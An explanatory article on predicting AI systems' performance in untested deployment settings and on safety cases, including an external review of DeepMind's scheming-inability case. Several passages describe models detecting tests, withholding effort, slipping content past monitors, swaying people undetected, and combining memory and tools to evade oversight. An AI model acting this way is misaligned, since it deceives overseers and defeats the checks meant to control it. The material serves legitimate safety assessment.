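# Predicting how capable AI systems will perform in new deployment contexts, and why safety assessment depends on it

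## What is being predicted, and why an average score is not enough

Predicting how an AI system will perform in a new deployment context means estimating, before it acts, how likely it is to succeed or do harm on tasks its developer never tested. The deployment context consists of the released system's users, their requests, the tools and data it can reach, and the surroundings it acts in. Developers test a system on a limited set of tasks and then release it to people who will ask it to do other things. For example, a hospital that buys a system to draft discharge letters has to judge how well it will work for that hospital's patients, and a government agency worried about cyberattacks has to judge what a system could do for an attacker with better software than the testers had.

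The usual evidence is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is normally the share that the system gets right. Older branches of computing also forecast from aggregate measures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that set out the forecasting of AI performance as a research area, mentions the time between bugs in software engineering and the average error in machine learning. Such measures are most useful when a program does one job under known conditions. A general-purpose language model has no single job to average over, because people use it for tasks as different as poetry, tax questions and database repair.

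### The prediction problem

Write s for the system, x for the task and c for the context. Let v be 1 if the outcome of interest occurs (a correct answer, say, or a harmful one) and 0 if it does not. The forecaster wants

P(v = 1 | s, x, c)

for one particular x and c, before s has run. A benchmark score is the mean of v over the tasks in the benchmark. It estimates the chance of success on one more task drawn at random from the same source, which is a different quantity.

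*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates the "base" problem, which the AI system solves, from the "alt" problem of predicting the result. The alt problem can be much easier. For example, a passenger who has never driven can guess that a car will struggle in fog. The predictor may be a person, a formula with one or two inputs, or an assessor, which is a separate model that estimates whether the system will succeed before the system attempts the task. The paper's examples of outcomes to predict include whether a language model will format a piece of data correctly, whether its answer will break a content policy, and how many working hours a coding assistant will save a software firm over six months.

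The paper's main illustration shows six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, with the same expected performance, 62.5%, over the same range of roads and weather. System A's failures vary with how winding the road is, and a simple curve with windingness as its only input predicts them quite well. B's failures vary with the fog. Predicting C's and D's failures requires both features. E and F seem to need a more complicated function, if their failures have any pattern at all.

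To simplify, suppose roads come in eight equally common grades of windingness, and system A completes every trip on the five straightest grades and none on the other three. Its average success rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. The right forecast is 100% for a motorway and 0% for a mountain pass, so the average is wrong on every trip. A's owner can prevent every failure by keeping it off the three most winding grades. Now suppose system F has a 3/8 chance of failing on any trip, whatever the road. For F, 62.5% is the best possible forecast for every trip, and restricting where it drives won't make it fail less often.

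The paper concludes that the more predictable system is preferable, all else being equal, but all else is often not equal. Most passengers would probably prefer a system that failed at random on one trip in a hundred to A, which has to be kept off three roads in eight. Where a failure can kill people, however, being able to predict it justifies a considerable loss of performance.

Real AI systems are uneven in much the same way as the imaginary cars, and researchers now call them "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes models that perform at expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) listed counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors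 in long workflows among the weak points of systems that could answer expert-level science questions. An examiner can usually assume that a person who passes an advanced exam could also pass the elementary one. That inference doesn't hold for jagged systems, and neither does much of the informal reasoning people use to extend a test result to a new case.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's own coding agents succeed at different tasks. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. In October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Their estimated success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% at writing code for inference and serving,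 the work of running finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) shows that these last two rates cover work between 1 August and 18 October, so they are not a breakdown of the 46%, which is itself the October rate for one band of task length rather than an overall rate.

None of these is an average over everything, and such an average would be hard to use because it changes with the mix of tasks. A researcher who gives the agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks should expect a success rate of 52%. With the same agents, the rate is 74% if nine in ten tasks are monitoring and 30% if nine in ten are serving code. The average in a new context is the sum of w(k) × p(k), where p(k) is the success rate on tasks of kind k and w(k) is the share of such tasks in that context. Test results provide evidence about p(k)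 but not about w(k), which users decide.

The same arithmetic makes trends over time hard to interpret. The estimate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise to 46%. The rate also depends on what counts as a success. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post under the same main title, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that post had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method before November, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but a success rate that includes tasks needing human intervention is clearly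 not a forecast of unattended work.

### How a deployment can differ from the tests

A task is in-distribution if it is of the same kind as the cases a system was trained or tested on, and out-of-distribution if it is not. The terms also apply to predictors. A request may be routine for a language model but unlike anything in the data used to train an assessor to predict that model's failures.

Deployments depart from tests in several ways, and the departures call for different evidence:

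- New items of a familiar kind. A model that answered 400 algebra problems now gets another from the same source. Here the average does well. If the score was 62.5%, the standard error from having only 400 problems is about 2.4 percentage points, and more problems will shrink it.
- New kinds of task. The developer tested algebra and the user wants a contract checked. More algebra problems will not help.
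- New tools and surroundings. An agent depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a language model its tools, instructions and memory, and a customer may build a better or worse one than the testers did. Surroundings can also change the input itself. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, cite classifiers meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which had learned to recognise the data source, quirks of the scanner and the position of the patient. Those cues stopped working under a change of setting.
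- New users. People phrase requests differently, know different amounts, and check the answers with more or less care. Sometimes the tests could never have covered them: an employer who validates a hiring model on past employees has no performance records for the applicants it turned away.
- A new model. The record of results belongs to earlier systems, and the forecaster wants to know about their successor, perhaps before it exists.

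The hiring example comes from Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They use the established term external validity for whether evidence extends to the populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which people will use a system. They also explain why a common safeguard, splitting the data at random, does little to establish it. Researchers usually shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the rest, so that the test cases are new to the model. But a random split can put the same artefact in both parts. Suppose most of the X-rays of sick patients in a collection came from one hospital, whose machine stamps a small mark in the corner. The mark will appear in both parts, so a model that relies only on the mark will pass the test. Its score is a fair estimate of performance on more X-rays from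 that collection, but it is nearly useless for predicting performance at a hospital with a different machine.

Deployment can also differ from testing in what counts as success. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Many coding benchmarks mark answers automatically by running tests on them, and METR took the result as a sign that such marking may overestimate performance in real use. The sample is small, and the size of the effect will have changed because the agents are now old. The cause doesn't depend on the agents' age, though, since automatic tests check whether code runs correctly and project maintainers want more than that.

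### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Forecasters judge their predictions mainly by two measures, and an average score does well on one and as badly as guessing on the other.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that the assessor gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose an assessor gives five tasks success probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the system succeeds on the tasks rated 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Pairing each of the three successes with each of the two failures gives six pairs. The assessor ranked five of them correctly and one incorrectly (the success at 0.4 is below the failure at 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

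Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated predictor gives each of a hundred tasks a 0.8 probability of success, about eighty should succeed. Calibration can worsen without changing the AUROC. Halving all five forecasts in the example leaves their ranking unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the forecasts now imply 1.4 successes when there were three.

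A forecaster who knows only that the system succeeds 60% of the time will give every task 0.6. On the five tasks above, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the system succeeds on 60% of the tasks, but the AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. For self-driving system A, in the crude version with eight grades of road, a forecaster who looks at the road gets an AUROC of 1, while one who relies on the average gets 0.5. For the version of F that fails at random, both get 0.5. The average also stays calibrated only while the mix of tasks stays the same. If A drives mostly in the mountains, a forecast of 62.5% becomes badly overconfident.

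Which measure matters more depends on the decision. Someone choosing which hundred of a thousand answers to send to a human checker needs a good ranking, but not accurate probabilities. A developer who will release a system only if the chance of serious harm is below one in a million needs an accurate probability, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. A predictor can score highly on a mixture of primary-school sums and research mathematics by telling the two apart, even if it cannot rank the research problems by how likely the system is to solve them.

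### The simplest model of a single attempt

To forecast one attempt from past results, a forecaster needs some rule linking systems to tasks. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, supplies the standard one. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each system has an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale, and

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

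The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a system with ability 1.5 and a task of difficulty 0.5, the gap is 1 and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The probability falls to 0.5 on a task of difficulty 1.5, where the gap is zero, and to about 0.12 on a task of difficulty 3.5, where the gap is −2. Each further point of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, roughly 2.7.

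Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems succeeded on which tasks. This improves on an average score because the forecast varies from task to task, but it relies on the strong assumption that the same tasks are hard for every system. When every system attempts the same tasks, the Rasch estimate of ability depends only on the total score. All six cars have the same total, so they get the same ability estimate and the same forecast for any given trip, even though A fails on bends and B fails in fog. The natural fix is a capability profile, which gives a system a separate level for each of several abilities.

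The other weakness is that the fitting procedure cannot estimate the difficulty of a task that no system has attempted, because it infers difficulty from the systems that have failed at the task. Forecasting performance on a new task requires some way to estimate its difficulty from the task itself.

### Evidence that scores fail to carry over

Researchers call the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in use the evaluation gap. This gap may be widening in safety testing. Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Prediction also becomes harder, because a model may behave differently in real use even if the deployment otherwise matches the test in every detail.

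Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, software engineering, health care and law in which, they argue, systems did well on benchmarks but were not very useful. (Their text also gives the count as 25 and as 24, but the table has 28 rows.) They sort the failures into three types. In one, which they call distributional concealment, the average looks fine while particular groups or settings do badly, as with the six cars. One of their examples is Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed from a small number of synthetic cases and a single institution's treatment preferences. Clinicians reportedly judged some of its recommendations "unsafe and incorrect".

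Better forecasting would not fix proxy displacement, which occurs when the measured outcome stands in for another that people care about. A widely used American health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs, which its users treated as a measure of need. Among people with the same risk score, those who were Black had on average 26.3% more chronic illnesses than those who were White. Without the bias, 46.5% of the patients automatically enrolled for extra help would have been Black, instead of 17.7%. The forecast may have been quite good, but v, in the notation above, was the wrong variable. Code generation has a similar problem. In one experiment, about 40% of the completions from GitHub's Copilot contained a recognised type of security weakness, and the usual pass rates do not measure security. The remaining type, temporal collapse, occurs when a short-term outcome is treated as a long-term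 one. Mental-health chatbots have reduced symptoms after two or three weeks, but systematic reviews find only weak and mixed evidence of benefit at longer follow-up.

Mondal and Bhardwaj's longest medical example is a sepsis-detection model sold by the records company Epic. They report in their introduction that it missed 67% of sepsis cases in outside use despite strong internal validation. In their table, they cite the same outside studies but list its AUROC as "high or reasonable". Both could be true, because AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, while the number of missed cases depends on the hospital's alarm threshold. But the paper does not reconcile the two results, and the case is weaker support than the 67% figure suggests.

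Other entries are less relevant. The one on AI-written study summaries involves no deployed system; the authors infer from memory experiments from 2006 and 2011 that summaries "plausibly" harm learning. The entry on false alarms in intensive care is about heart monitors. More importantly, Mondal and Bhardwaj chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so the collection shows that systems with good scores can still fail in use, in many fields and for several reasons, but not how often this happens.

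Some scores do carry over, at least for a narrow claim. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It closely matched ophthalmologists' judgements in a retrospective evaluation, and there is a sound biological reason to expect the disease to show in such photographs. The researchers accept this as good evidence that the software can detect the disease, but say that whether a particular clinic can let it guide referrals also depends on the clinic's image quality, its patients and what else its doctors know about them.

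## Why safety assessment rests on forecasts about untested settings

A developer deciding whether to release a model is in much the same position as the clinic with its eye-disease software, except that a mistake can affect many more people. Two premises lead to the conclusion that the developer needs a forecast:

1. Whether a release is safe depends on what the system will do in its deployment context.
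2. Tests cover only part of what it will do there.

Test results alone therefore cannot show that a release is safe. Showing that also requires a claim about the untested settings, which is a forecast even if nobody writes it down.

Some arithmetic shows how much can depend on it. Let t be the share of future use that the tests represent well, h(T) the rate of serious harm in that share, and h(U) the rate in the rest. The overall rate is

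H = t × h(T) + (1 − t) × h(U).

Suppose the tests represent 60% of future use and the rate of harm there is practically zero. Then the overall rate of harm is 0.4 times the rate in untested uses. A developer that will accept at most one harmful outcome in 100,000 uses needs the rate in untested uses to be no higher than one in 40,000. Its tests contain no direct evidence about that rate, so it needs a reason to believe either that the untested uses resemble the tested ones or that the system is incapable of the harm in both.

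Engineers in older fields also have to predict how systems will behave in untested settings, but the way they design those systems makes this easier. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power build to precise specifications and trace hazards component by component. The same inputs produce the same outputs, so an engineer can often work out how a part will behave in a situation nobody has tried. Developers of large AI models instead discover capabilities after training, and the risks change with fine-tuning, the scaffold and the deployment context. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

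### Safety cases and the inability argument

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to industries such as energy and transport, where a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether following design rules was enough. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. Critics argue that adequate safety cases are very hard to write or review, so the practice can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

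AI companies have started to work towards safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called them an "aspirational north star" but acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation safety cases would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that could support such a case: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

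*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares several arguments that a system is safe to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or not be the kind of person who steals (trustworthiness). A security firm might also vouch for the diamond's safety (deference to a credible AI adviser).

An inability argument is the simplest of these for AI. The developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six steps, and only two of them report something the developer has already done or seen:

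| Step in the inability argument | Is it a forecast? |
|---|---|
| A red team, people who look for ways to cause harm with the system, has identified harmful strategies. | No. This is a record of work done. |
| A system that cannot do certain safe "proxy tasks" cannot carry out those strategies either. | Yes, from test tasks to real attacks. |
| The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (further training) to do them. | No. This is an observation. |
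| Fine-tuning reliably draws out the system's ability at the proxy tasks. | Partly. It implies that nobody else will draw out much more. |
| The system will remain incapable throughout the deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it. | Yes, about later versions and uses. |
| The red team is competitive with users and the system itself at finding harmful strategies. | Yes, about people and ideas the developer has not met. |

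Proxy tasks are necessary because direct tests, such as letting a model try to help build a biological weapon, would often be dangerous. One of the paper's example proxies is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. Another is opening an account on an online labour marketplace without help, which stands in for the ability to support itself and spread on the internet. A system might fail at the sign-up page but still do well at the remaining steps if a person opened the account for it.

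The elicitation step (getting the system to perform at its best during tests) can also fail. The usual method is to train the system on human demonstrations of the task, but there might be too few of them, or the system might be able to succeed in a way they don't show. Clymer and colleagues say the assumptions behind this method are poorly understood.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four steps that involve prediction, and errors in them are independent. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one of them fails, the system may still be harmless, but the argument no longer supports that conclusion.

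*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of argument to cyberattacks. A developer following the template picks a threat, such as a technical novice using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and then tests the model on hacking exercises. The paper calls the move from the threat to the exercises "substitution", because it replaces a claim about the threat with a claim about something similar. The forecast is the assumption that the exercises and test conditions represent the real world. The paper's diagrams show this assumption as a separate "side-claim" that needs its own evidence, which at least makes it hard to overlook.

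Buhl and colleagues' illustrative sketch defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least 10⁻⁷ of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Goemans and colleagues state their threshold in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a probability of that kind. A threshold in words seems right for now, because a numerical limit is only useful to someone who can forecast well enough to tell which side of it a system is on.

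### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) for the internal use of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published an external review of the argument, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind also argued, based on tests, that the model it tested lacked sufficient ability. If both abilities are necessary, the absence of either one is enough to rule out the harm.

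Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Each first read it alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They then checked the logic claim by claim, built their own model of the deployed system, outlined ways the system could cause severe harm and weighed the test evidence. They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. They said they were trying to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter a developer's tendency to look for confirmation. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

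The first objection to the evaluations is that the tests covered little. In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted roughly three distinct tests instead of eleven. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support, one that required the model to cover its tracks and one that required it to get prohibited content past a monitor. They considered two others weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

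A failed test was also hard to interpret. A model that leaves the configuration file alone may fail to recognize that the file matters, may lack persistence or skill with tools, or may recognize that the file matters and not act. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model withheld effort. The reviewers concluded that the results gave "moderate confirmation" that the model could not reliably do what the tests measured, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. They reached the same conclusions for stealth and situational awareness.

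Those verdicts rest on comparing how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. Some invented numbers show why the same failures support the narrow claim more strongly than the claim about deployment. If the chance of seeing these failures is 95% when the model lacks the tested skill and 15% when it has it, the ratio is about 6.3. That is enough to move someone from 50% to 86% confidence in the narrow claim. But a model that could become situationally aware with the help of memory and tools might well fail tests that supply neither, so the chance of seeing the failures if the deployment claim is false could be as high as 60%. The ratio then drops to about 1.6, and the same person moves from 50% to only 61% confidence in that claim. The reviewers published no such figures because the inputs are highly subjective and the tests overlap.

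Tools and accumulated context are the main reason the second ratio is low. The reviewers' model of a realistic internal deployment has eleven components, including a memory, a gateway to tools, access controls, safety monitors and human reviewers. By their account, DeepMind's tests examined only one, the language model. The other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, an agent might read in one session which server stores the audit logs, and in another that nobody reviews changes to a certain file. If its memory keeps both facts, it gains some situational awareness that a single-session test would miss. A scaffold could also chain together actions that each look innocent, so that the whole sequence goes unnoticed even if the model isn't very stealthy.

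Barrett and colleagues also object more generally to black-box testing, in which testers observe what a system does without examining how it works. They say that systems that could cause severe harm are usually required to have a failure probability of around 10⁻⁹, and that no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing alone. Safety engineers in other industries supplement testing with formal analysis, operating experience, knowledge of the design and independent checks on the organisation. Barrett and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment.

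DeepMind anticipated several of these objections in its paper, acknowledging that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that better scaffolds could raise performance, and that the model might underperform deliberately. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, and limited it to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that DeepMind did not quantify the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. They also note that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities in question, since an agent that understands its surroundings is more useful.

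Parts of the review are less persuasive. To rebut the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, the reviewers cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital, both of which began with a faulty software change. Knight lost more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events count against DeepMind's headline claim, which covered any severe harm by a misaligned model, but they were accidents, so they are weak evidence about scheming, which most of DeepMind's paper discusses. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, while acknowledging that they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. These problems do not affect their main finding that the evidence weakens at the step from the tests to the deployment.

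Some later reviewers have had closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises.

### How a capability map could help

A capability profile could strengthen an inability argument where it is weakest because, unlike a failed proxy task, it shows how far a system is from a dangerous ability and which abilities it falls short on.

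Suppose an attack requires level 4 in both security knowledge and long-range planning. System P has level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in planning, while system Q has the reverse, so each has an average level of 3. Both fail all twenty attempts at a proxy task with the same demands. Then a customer adds planning software that breaks the work into short steps, which lowers the planning demand to level 2. P now meets both demands, while Q is still two levels short in knowledge. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the test scores, but could have predicted it from the two profiles and worked out in advance which tools would be risky to connect to each system.

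This bears on the reviewers' complaint about tools and accumulated context. A memory that carries facts between sessions, or a prompt that describes the surroundings, reduces what the model has to work out. If the developer can rate that reduction on the same scale as the model's abilities, the developer can estimate its effect before anyone builds the full system. The rating could be wrong, so the developer still has to check the estimate on some complete systems.

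Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend, without proposing a full map, that developers demonstrate a "margin of safety", ideally by measuring dangerous capabilities on a continuous scale with the help of component tasks and easier versions of the task. A margin matters because better scaffolding and prompting can make a system more capable while it is in use. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of such expected improvements, and requires a new safety case if progress exceeds the buffer. If a system is three levels short of a dangerous capability and is expected to gain one level, a margin of two levels remains. A score of zero on a hard test can't be used this way, because a system gets zero whether it narrowly failed or was nowhere near passing.

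Mapping several of a system's abilities can also help show where threats don't follow the usual order of difficulty. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to begin with the threats that require the least sophisticated capabilities, because a system incapable of these is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere. This works well if the same tasks are hard for every system. But a system with uneven abilities might fail at a simple attack because it handles web browsers badly and succeed at a more sophisticated one that needs only code.

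Maps also don't help with harmful strategies that the red team fails to imagine, because a developer can rate a strategy's demands only after someone has thought of it. A map may also omit an ability that matters. The objection to black-box testing applies to profiles too, since testers build them from observed behaviour. Withheld effort would lower the measured levels, and a profile describes what a system can do, not what it tends to do. The case for maps is therefore that they make one kind of forecast more specific and easier to check, and their value depends on how accurately profiles predict success on unfamiliar tasks.

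### Alternatives to better forecasts

Where the deployment setting is narrow, it makes sense to test the system there instead of forecasting how it will perform. A hospital can try a letter-drafting system on its own records and have its own doctors check the results, and it will learn more than it could from any public benchmark. Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend testing the whole deployed system instead of mainly the base model.

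A general-purpose model has no single deployment setting in which to test it. Chan points out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that real conditions probably vary too much for exhaustive testing, and that users keep finding things the testers missed. People got round GPT-4's safeguards shortly after its release. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, substantially improved performance on many tasks, but researchers discovered it only after GPT-3 was in use, so earlier tests would not have included it, even in the deployment setting. Testing a model where it will be used reduces how far a forecast must extrapolate, but even a hospital that does this must still predict how the model will perform on next year's patients from its results on this year's.

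Another option is to assume that the system is capable of harm and add safeguards. Developers increasingly have to do this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the Astra model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A developer can hardly argue that such a model is incapable of harm, and OpenAI says that Astra requires stronger safeguards. Clymer and colleagues had expected inability arguments to stop working as systems became more useful.

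Safeguards change what the developer has to predict. It now claims that neither users nor the system can get round the controls, rather than that the system cannot carry out an attack. Clymer and colleagues show that the argument for this claim reuses the same steps: a red team, proxy tasks, elicitation and continued inability. The developer's red team has an advantage over an outsider because it knows the countermeasures and can try attack after attack. But safeguards may work less well in use than in tests. Another of Barrett and colleagues' counter-cases concerns human oversight, which can weaken when agents produce more than people can realistically review, or when reviewers come to trust the agents and stop looking closely. The developer therefore has to predict how people will work with the model as well as how the model will behave.

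Staged release is probably the best of the alternatives, because it replaces part of the forecast with observation. A developer can give access to a few hundred users, monitor the results, and expand access if no serious problems appear. Staged release can also catch problems nobody anticipated. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to catch novel kinds of cyberattack, because a developer cannot write a proxy task for an attack no one has imagined.

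Before each expansion, the developer still has to forecast how the system will perform with new users from how it performed with earlier ones. Early users may be vetted companies with no interest in attacking anyone, and months of their good behaviour would be little evidence of what criminals will do with the system later. Staging also works only if the developer can reverse an expansion. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively withdraw an open-source model, because people can copy and redistribute it, so they say its safety case may need more foresight. The same is true for any harm that is severe and irreversible the first time it happens, because observing it then is too late to help. Staged release and forecasting work better together, because the developer can use a prediction made before each stage to decide what to watch for, and a surprising result is a reason to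 stop expanding.

### Scoring developers on their predictions

If safety depends on forecasts, a regulator might reasonably ask how good a developer's forecasts are. Chan, writing on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes testing this with a "prediction evaluation". Someone sees one set of test results for a model and then has to predict the results of another set.

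Chan's main example is a hypothetical licensing regime for high-risk models. The developer submits its model and its own test results to the regulator. The regulator then writes new tests, perhaps of the same type but with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail. The developer's staff work in a monitored environment where they cannot run the new tests on the model. They predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares their predictions with the model's actual results.

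The new tests can differ from the old ones in ways that imitate deployment. The regulator could give the model different tools, such as web access, since users will attach tools of their own, or it could ask about a different set of chemical weapons than the developer did. A developer should be able to predict whether web access will change the outcome if it understands why its model failed the original tests, but it can only guess if all it knows is the pass rate.

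Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on the yes/no questions as evidence of poor understanding. The regulator could respond by asking for more extensive tests or requiring closer monitoring after release. In more serious cases, it could block deployment or further training until the developer meets conditions such as predicting well in a later round. The severity of the response would depend on how much harm the model could do.

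A developer can beat the 50% benchmark without understanding the model. If the model fails 90 of 100 tests, a developer that answers "no" every time is right 90% of the time. Asking for probabilities would help, because the regulator could then check the AUROC, which does not reward giving every test the same answer. To address the same problem, Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

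Underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. But then the developer's safest strategy is to predict that the model can do everything. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction as well as the answer, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan acknowledges two doubts about scoring developers on their predictions. First, a developer that is unsure how its results generalise could run more tests instead of making predictions, and if every test went well, it might be justified in going ahead even though some results surprised it. Second, prediction might be so hard that every developer scores badly, which would be useful to learn once but would give a regulator little reason to repeat the exercise for each model. The first doubt seems weaker where the stakes are high.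 More tests cover more of the model's future uses, but surprising results are evidence that the developer's beliefs about the untested uses are unreliable, and the release depends on those beliefs.

A good score also has limits, because the regulator's questions are still tests. A developer could accurately predict its model's results on them and still be wrong about real use, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Publishing forecasts before release and checking them against what users encounter would directly test predictions about real use. Chan's scheme has the advantage of giving the regulator an answer while it can still refuse the release.

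## Describing tasks and AI systems on the same scales

To predict a model's results on a regulator's new tests, a developer needs a way to compare those tests with the ones the model has already taken. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published the most fully developed method in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, April 2026). They rate each task on 18 kinds of demand and call the collection of rated tasks ADeLe, for Annotated Demand Levels. They then run a model on thousands of these tasks and estimate the highest level of each demand it can meet. These estimates form the model's capability profile, which uses the same scales as the tasks' demand levels, so anyone can subtract one from the other.

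The ratings come from the text of the task, not from records of which systems have solved it. This avoids a weakness of the Rasch model, which can't assign a difficulty to a task that no system has attempted.

### The 18 scales

Eleven scales cover general abilities: attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, picking out relevant information, critical thinking, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five other scales cover knowledge of everyday life and of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences.

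The other two scales record features that make a task harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. For example, an exercise of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, needs no more quantitative reasoning than a single addition. But a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time if its errors are independent.

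A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the task wrong by guessing. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project website, *ADeLe v1.0*, the team calculates it from the number of answer options, so a four-option question would normally score 75%.

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric describing levels 0 to 5+, with three example tasks per level. The rubrics are in the supplement, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Here is a shortened version of the one for quantitative reasoning:

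| Level | What the task requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reasoning about quantities | Name the capital of Japan. |
| 1 | Counting or simple comparison | Say who has more apples, a person with 7 or a person with 5. |
| 2 | Simple, direct calculation | Find the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount. |
| 3 | Moderately complex relationships, with some quantities left to infer | Work out how long 100 bacteria take to reach 10,000 if they double every 30 minutes. |
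| 4 | Advanced mathematical concepts | Use calculus to find the volume of a solid made by rotating the area between two curves. |
| 5+ | Expert work with abstract mathematics | Design a drug trial that allows for many confounding variables and their interactions. |

Zhou and colleagues base the levels on what share of people could do the task, so that a 4 on one scale is comparable with a 4 on another. A task's level is the lowest number l for which a random group of 10^l people would contain, at least 95% of the time, someone who gets it right. (They say "highest", but a larger group always does at least as well, so they must mean lowest.) By this rule, about 3% to 26% of people can do a level 2 task, and about 0.03% to 0.3% can do a level 4 task.

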